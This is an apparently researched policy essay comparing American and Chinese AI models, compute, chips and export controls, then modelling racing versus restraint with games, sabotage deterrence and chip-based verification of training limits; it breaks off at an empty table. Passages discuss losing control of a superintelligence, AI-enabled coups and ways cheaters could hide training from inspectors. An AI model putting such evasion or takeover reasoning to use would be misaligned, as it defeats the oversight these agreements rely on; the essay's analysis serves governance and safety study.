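In early December 2026, the best commercially available American AI model was about three months ahead of the best Chinese one. The United States had about seven times as much computing power as China and an even larger advantage in AI chip output. Outsiders cannot measure the lead in unreleased models, and there is no good measure of how widely each country uses AI in its economy and armed forces. Politicians tend to call all of these "the lead". Export controls act directly on only two of them, compute and chip manufacture, so they can work as intended without changing the gap between models.

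### Models that the public can use

The three-month figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a proprietary model on public sale had matched its score on a test index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368.

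The number depends a good deal on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, so its customers had the model 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The measure gives the time since American companies were where Moonshot is now, which may differ from the time Moonshot needs to reach Fable 5.2.

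Other tests give different estimates of the lead. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of capability. Its *Open-weight models* page also tracks models' skill at cyberattacks, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| What the test measures | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
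| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyberattack skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so on its tests the follower has been catching up.

Tests with published questions probably understate the lead, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The figures may be out of date, but the pattern is a reason to suspect that an estimate of three months is too low.

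### Open against closed is not China against America

Raschka's headline figure measures the gap between open and closed models, and it compares countries only because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed one is American. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was itself 177 days behind the frontier, so a gap between open and closed models doesn't show that one country is behind another. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its weights, it would drop out of the comparison without getting any worse at AI.

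The gap between open and closed models matters more for misuse. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before criminals everywhere have the same tool, and it is not very long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

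None of these tests covers models that companies have not released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between unreleased models could be the most important one if AI is now speeding up AI research, because a company can use a model to help develop its successor long before selling it. That gap could also be smaller than the public one if Chinese companies hold back good models too.

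### Compute, chips and use

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest estimate of where the world's AI compute is, based on customs records and production data. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

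The contrast is even greater between single sites. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. But TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the United States shares its lead in chip manufacture with its partners and could lose it in a war over the island.

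The two countries' use of AI is the hardest to compare. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue is a poor guide to use, because a factory that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers pays the developer nothing. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about being first, China may be much closer to the US in use than in sales. Military use is also hard to compare because it is largely secret.

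### How export controls work

A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of AI chips working together. The chips constantly exchange results, and each one sits idle when data arrives late. A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but then needs more electricity, faster connections and better software. Huawei has done this by linking 384 chips into one system, while a comparable Nvidia system has 72. The software is a harder problem because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The paper predicts that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

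The United States controls three things that a developer or chipmaker would need:

- **Finished chips** above a set level of performance, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology.
- **High-bandwidth memory**, stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly.
- **Chipmaking machines**, above all the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

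The controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI thinks SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, will be unable to get beyond the equivalent of the industry's 5-nanometre generation before the end of the decade, while TSMC plans to reach 1.4 nanometres by 2029. Memory is the tighter limit for now. About a third of the AI chips Huawei makes this year will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

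Controls on finished chips leak more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but trade statistics also show signs of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

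A Chinese company can also avoid the controls by renting chips in a foreign data centre. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

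The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Regulators count linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

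These limits took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to know whether they work. Much of their effect will depend on the word "knows", because a Chinese company that rents through a firm registered elsewhere may be hard to recognise. The exporter also has little commercial reason to check unless the government punishes carelessness.

### The H200 sales and Chinese self-sufficiency

The new rule seems inconsistent with a decision Trump made a year earlier. After a summit with Xi in 2025, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running advanced models. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and weaker chips, and began to consider each application separately under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

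Supporters of the controls were alarmed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and would help its labs close the gap with leading American models.

Sales fell far short of that, largely because the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's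 Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

Each H200 counts as one H100 in this comparison because the two chips do the same amount of arithmetic per second, though the H200 has more and faster memory.

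| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| Threshold for rented compute in the November rule | About 760 |

The chips in Hong Kong would add the equivalent of about two-thirds of a year of Huawei's production. Beijing was prepared to keep them off the mainland even though Chinese companies face growing demand for compute.

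Critics say export controls push China to build what it cannot buy, and Beijing's restraint is some evidence for this. A government has good reason not to depend on a rival again after that rival has cut off its chips. Chinese chips already run popular AI models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Companies that have to use Huawei's chips also bring it revenue and help it find faults in its software.

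But China wanted its own technology industry before 2022. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recalls that China shut out Google in the 2010s partly to foster domestic companies. China now struggles to manufacture the chips, a problem that determination alone does not solve. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will produce for it in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

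The controls have therefore probably deprived China of more compute than they have led it to create, and this should remain true until about 2030. After that the forecast is much less certain, because Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030 to get around the limits of its lithography, and China may eventually build better lithography machines itself. If Beijing keeps American chips out, US decisions about selling them will matter less, and US controls on memory and chipmaking machines will matter more, because those controls restrict the industry Beijing is trying to build.

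### Why the models are so close

A sevenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of more than three months. Suppose Chinese developers had a seventh of the Americans' training compute and used the same methods. They could match today's American models once better methods had cut the computation needed to a seventh. That would take about 21 months if the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty. It would still take nearly six months at the sixtyfold yearly reduction that Barnett gives as the top of the range.

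Some of the difference may arise because Americans divide their chips among several competing companies and use much of their compute to serve customers. The US government's explanation is distillation, in which a company questions a stronger model in bulk and trains on the answers. This gives it worked examples that would otherwise take a lot of compute and skilled labour to produce. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

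Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. According to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

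Three anonymous people, at least some of whom may have a stake in the answer, cannot settle this. Open-weight models' better scores on published tests are as consistent with ordinary tuning to the tests as with heavy copying. Kimi's timing suggests that copying does not explain all of its performance. Moonshot launched it 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1, which left little time to collect a rival's answers, train on them and prepare a product. Moonshot could have learned from earlier American models, but then it must have made the remaining improvement itself.

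Even if distillation explains only a modest part of Chinese progress, it forces American companies to choose between earning money from their lead and protecting it, because when they sell a better model, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Chip controls don't prevent this, since the answers leave the country as text. Companies can check who their customers are and block accounts that ask questions in bulk, but a determined buyer can spread the questions over many accounts. They could also keep their best models private, but they would lose the sales that help pay for the next ones.

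### Whether a decisive lead is available

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, doubts in *The Myth of the AI Race* that either country can gain a lasting, decisive advantage. Chan's testimony to Congress supports this doubt, since two countries that want different things from AI may each lead in what they care about. Evidence from public models also supports the sceptics so far. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. After four years of chip controls, China has a small share of the world's AI compute but is still only months behind.

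The controls may still have affected models. Without them, Chinese companies would have had more compute and might have caught up or gone ahead, though nobody can observe that alternative. But the record is evidence against the hope that a large lead in chips will by itself produce a large lead in AI.

Automated research could change that by tying the number of researchers to compute. Each copy of an AI researcher needs chips to run on, so a country with seven times the compute could have about seven times the researchers, whereas human researchers do not produce seven times as many good ideas when given seven times as many chips. The country could also keep its AI researchers inside the laboratory, where rivals could not question them. American compute might then give the US a much larger advantage than it has so far, and past gaps between public models would be a poor guide to future ones.

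A spy who stole the weights of an unreleased American model could still remove most of the lead in model quality overnight, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. China would have fewer chips than the United States to run it on, though, and how much that mattered would depend on how many copies the work required.

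## Whether a lead makes the United States safer

Even a lead secure from espionage would not guarantee American safety. It might give American companies time to be careful, but it might also push China to take greater risks to catch up, or even to attack. Economists and strategists have studied these possibilities with simple games in which each country chooses between racing and holding back. The games help show which beliefs justify which policy, though they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

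### How the level of risk changes the game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4, in arbitrary units. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each gets 2.5. But if at least one races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *q*, and both get −100 instead.

| What the countries do | Without a catastrophe | Expected value at *q* = 2% | Expected value at *q* = 10% |
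|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 10 for the racer, −5 for the other | 7.8 and −6.9 | −1 and −14.5 |
| Both race | 2.5 each | 0.45 each | −7.75 each |

At 2%, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 0.45 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. At 10%, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because racing alone is worth −1. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because racing is then worth −7.75 and holding back −14.5. This is a stag hunt. The countries may hold back together, or they may race only because neither trusts the other.

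The game changes when racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint. Solving 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 4 gives *q* = 6/110, or about 5.5%.

Much of the dispute over treaties is about *q*, the risk of catastrophe. Two officials can agree about China's intentions and the value of winning, yet disagree about a treaty because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 10%. Trump, who calls the existential threat a hoax, is in effect playing the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei, who puts the risk at 10 to 25%, is playing the stag hunt. His condition for a pause is a verifiable freeze that includes China, which is what a player of that game should want. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimates. The risk at which the game becomes a stag hunt also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If its payoff were −1,000, a risk of 0.6% would be enough.

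In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying, so inspectors can help only if getting caught leads to punishment. The obvious punishment is for the other country to start racing as well. At *q* = 2%, this threat deters cheating if the chance of catching a cheat in time is above about 52%.

In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if the other complies, so each needs assurance that the other will. The more dangerous both countries think AI is, the less assurance they need. At *q* = 6%, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 92% chance that the other will. That threshold falls to 57% at *q* = 10% and 27% at *q* = 20%.

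Both governments have to believe in the danger, however. If Washington puts the risk at 2% and Beijing puts it at 10%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race because it expects this. A government that shared MIRI's view of the risk would mostly want assurance that others were complying, but MIRI's draft treaty may need its sanctions and airstrikes to deter governments that don't share that view.

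### What more detailed games add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds the same two games without choosing particular numbers. In its model, each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first but imposes a risk on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone outweighs that risk, and otherwise a coordination game much like the stag hunt.

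They also consider what the countries gain before artificial general intelligence arrives. If careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and the breakthrough is probably far off, the countries have more to lose by abandoning restraint. Recursive self-improvement may therefore make cooperation harder by bringing the breakthrough closer, although it also makes cooperation more valuable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

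All these results depend on how much a second racer adds to the danger. In the worked game it adds nothing, so a country whose rival is already racing has no safety reason to stay out of the race. If instead one racer created a 10% risk and a second raised it to more than about 17%, each country should hold back whatever the other did, and they would hardly need a treaty.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where two developers can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, the developers may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. The model is of companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

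*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that states will race however large the catastrophe. Its reasoning is that a catastrophe would harm both countries whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect either country's choice between going first and being beaten. This holds only if a country is sure its rival will race. If it thinks the rival might hold back, its own decision may determine whether anyone runs the risk.

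### Rivals, knowledge and skill

The worked game also treats the risk as fixed, but real developers can lower it by taking more care. In the best-known model of that choice, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team has chosen a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

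A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues work out the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

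| Weight of skill (*μ*) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk falls as skill matters more, because a team gains less by skimping on safety. Risk usually rises with the number of teams, although extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Lower enmity between teams also reduces risk. With two teams, *μ* at 2 and every team's capability public, halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

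More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. A team that sees a close rival knows it must give up safety to stay ahead, while a team that can't see its rival's progress has less reason to think that a given cut in safety will win the race. This seems to count against inspections, since each country would learn from them how far the other had got.

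But Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A developer that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break an understanding. The two models reach different results because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's developers can punish a rival by racing. Governments can also react, so knowing a rival's progress is more likely to help when they have an agreement to enforce and to do harm when they do not.

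### Why a lead might provoke an attack

The people who most want the United States to build superintelligence first often expect it to give its owner overwhelming military power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, and also assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous, even for the country in front.

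1. A superintelligence that gave a decisive military advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or the other side could still threaten to retaliate.
2. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would have reason to stop it before it succeeded, because afterwards it would be too late.
4. They might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, less dangerous than waiting.

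Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. It might keep its project secret, but something that large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the technology have more reason to attack.

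The United States would face two further dangers even if nobody attacked. The first is losing control of its own AI. A sudden leap in capability is most likely to give one country a decisive advantage, but it also leaves researchers the least time to learn how to control the new system. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control. The second danger is a coup, which would be much easier if Americans did control a superintelligence, because the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

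Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those values, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that inspection could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

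This follows from the payoffs, but the payoffs rest on assumptions about most of the disputed questions. Someone who puts the danger at 2% will place a much higher value on racing while the other side holds back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman also assume that domination by a rival is as bad as human extinction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies the same assumption as a weakness in its own model, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting it could make racing more tempting, because a country would have less to fear from losing the race.

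The correction can also favour restraint. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it otherwise. The United States should go ahead if it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, but hold back if it thinks extinction is more than about twice as bad.

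The argument also applies only to a sudden and decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence, so they are not objecting to export controls in themselves. Even where their assumptions hold, a rival would attack only if it believed that the attack would work and would not escalate into nuclear war. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but players do not bear the consequences of starting a war. The danger seems real, though nobody can quantify it reliably.

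### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same fear but expect it to restrain the leader. They argue that a superpower has reason to stop a rival's bid for dominance whether or not the rival can control its AI, because its own survival is at risk either way. If every superpower knows that the others would disable such a project, none has much reason to begin one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

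Sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The precedents it gives include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The arrangement is stable only if each country can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

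The visibility condition is hard to meet. Satellite images can reveal a large new data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a better AI. A company that automated its research might make its most dangerous progress in data centres that were already years old. If copies of the model were stored elsewhere, destroying those data centres would delay the project but not end it.

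The countries would also need to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but AI improves gradually over many training runs. A government that attacks early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits, it may act too late. If the two sides set different thresholds, one may cross the other's without realising. They could reduce this danger by agreeing on a limit in advance, but that would be a step towards the treaty that sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

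The historical precedents for sabotage are only moderately encouraging. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also mentions American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) may also weaken as the leader's AI improves. Mutual assured destruction works because neither side can prevent retaliation, but a country with much better AI might learn to block cyberattacks or hide its work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that technological advances may make deterrence temporary. A follower that expected to lose its ability to sabotage the leader would have a reason to use it soon. MAIM therefore works best when neither country is far ahead, which makes it a poor argument for building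 a long lead.

### When a clear lead calms a race

*Racing to the Precipice* also provides the best formal case for a lead. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that leads by 1 can take every precaution and still win. The follower can overtake only by taking more risk than the leader, which is not worthwhile if the lead is large enough.

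The follower might even give up. Economists have found that followers can do this in models of patent races, which Fudenberg and Koh cite among the forerunners of their work. But a company that abandons a patent race loses some money and can work on something else. If China's leaders thought that losing would leave them at America's mercy, they would have a strong reason to continue from far behind. They have not given up so far, despite four years of chip controls and a large disadvantage in compute.

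Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how a lead can help in one situation and hurt in another. In their model, a country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses", meaning it develops AI safely but more slowly and may still win. The table applies their formulas to two equal countries and to a pair in which the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.

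| Cost of losing control | Equal countries | One country clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear lead is most useful when the cost is between 3.56 and 8.86. Equal countries might race because they don't trust each other, but a leader is willing to pause whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Between 1.59 and 3.56, a lead prevents the best outcome. Equal countries could both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, but a follower takes advantage of the leader's caution and races. The risk is then about 6%, compared with 15% if equal countries raced, so a lead in this range lowers the risk if an agreement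 fails but also makes an agreement harder to keep.

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single player, but how careful a developer is depends on its lead over its closest rival. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that is usually another American company. The United States could be a year ahead of China while its companies still cut corners to beat each other.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each laboratory has more reason to hurry when there are more of them. In an illustrative case, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that applied to all three would extend this to 69 months. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down by less than it does. A national lead therefore makes the country safer only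 if the government, or an agreement among the companies, prevents competition between them from using up the extra time.

Gan's companion paper on agreements between countries estimates how much safety a lead could provide. In a pessimistic scenario, a full-speed race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a leader six months ahead pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the risk falls to 29%. Halving how fast the follower learns from the leader allows a pause of about 15 months and reduces the risk to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter allows a pause of 13.5 months and reduces the risk to 24%. These figures depend on invented inputs, but they support the idea that a well-used lead can be very valuable, and that preventing copying may be worth at least as much as restricting chips.

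A badly timed slowdown can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan also tests a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk, which slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable. If one ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it also gives a less careful follower time to catch up, and the chance that at least one country causes a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

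All these estimates assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's project, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the follower goes on to finish its own, less safe system, and the risk when both countries pause for 24 months rises from 7% to 79%. Being first protects Americans from a Chinese accident only if the United States can prevent or survive it.

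But Katzke and Futerman expect Beijing to fear an America that can shut down China's AI projects. The case for a lead is therefore strongest if the United States can make the follower's AI safe without threatening its government, for example by sharing safety methods or building defences that work against anyone's runaway AI. It also requires American companies to use the lead to work on safety, and Chinese leaders to believe they can live with coming second. The case that a lead provokes war holds only if Beijing expects a decisive American advantage, sees it coming, and thinks it can stop it without unbearable losses.

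The current US lead of a few months probably leaves China enough hope of catching up that it has little reason to attack, but it also leaves American companies little time for caution. A lead of one or two years, which Anthropic wants, would ease the pressure on those companies to cut corners but increase China's temptation to sabotage them. Washington could reduce that temptation by telling Beijing in advance how it would use the time, and by letting outsiders check that American companies had slowed down.

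## Whether limits can be verified

An agreement to slow down or stop is worth little to a country that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. The United States and China could probably begin verifying a ceiling on the very largest training runs within about a year if they accepted intrusive inspections. A ceiling as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to verify, and limits on research would be harder still.

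### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model requires chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that inspectors account for chips, which are bulkier and more specialised.

Chips are also hard to make in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced ones. They think governments could probably prevent secret production for years by monitoring those factories and the supply of chipmaking machines.

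The number of chips a training run needs is easy to work out. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which training typically uses about 40%. In 90 days, or roughly 7.8 million seconds, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the run draws about 45 megawatts (MW).

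| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 0.0045 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW |

Scher and Thiergart compare 6 MW to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. By that measure, the largest run in the table uses the same power as 41,000 homes, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses the same power as 400 and could pass for an ordinary business. If inspectors lost track of 13 days of Huawei's current output, that would be enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while three hours' output would be enough for 10²⁴.

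The kind of inspection a treaty needs depends on where it sets the limit on training compute. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which means runs of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP or more. MIRI's proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, so their favourable conclusions about verification may not apply to it.

A low ceiling also requires more exact measurement. If inspectors can account for 99% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the missing 1% equals the work of 1,000 chips. In 90 days, those chips could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a thirtieth of a run of 10²⁶.

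### Why the ceiling would have to keep falling

The computation needed to train an equally good model falls by about two-thirds each year, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Together, these cut the power needed for training by a factor of nearly five each year. If training a model takes 45 MW this year, training an equally good one would take less than 0.5 MW in about three years. If Barnett's highest estimate of algorithmic progress is right, that drop would take about one year.

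Inspectors can respond by lowering the compute limit, but they then have to watch smaller clusters, which have many more legitimate owners. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot withhold a given ability indefinitely by limiting compute. They would use inspection mainly to watch the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before they spread. This approach suits a slowdown of a year or two much better than a halt of decades, which would also need limits on chip production and research.

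The size of a training run is also only a rough guide to danger. Scher and Thiergart use size because nobody can yet define dangerous development precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it. They expect governments may later also have to monitor the further training and everyday use of finished models.

### Checking what declared data centres do

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions: whether a declared data centre is doing the work its operator claims, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the data centre is also doing something else, and whether the country has undeclared data centres. A country that wanted to cheat would concentrate on whichever question inspectors answer worst, so the system is only about as reliable as their answer to that question.

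Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to prepare each method if governments strongly supported the work.

| Method | What it can detect | Time to prepare | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
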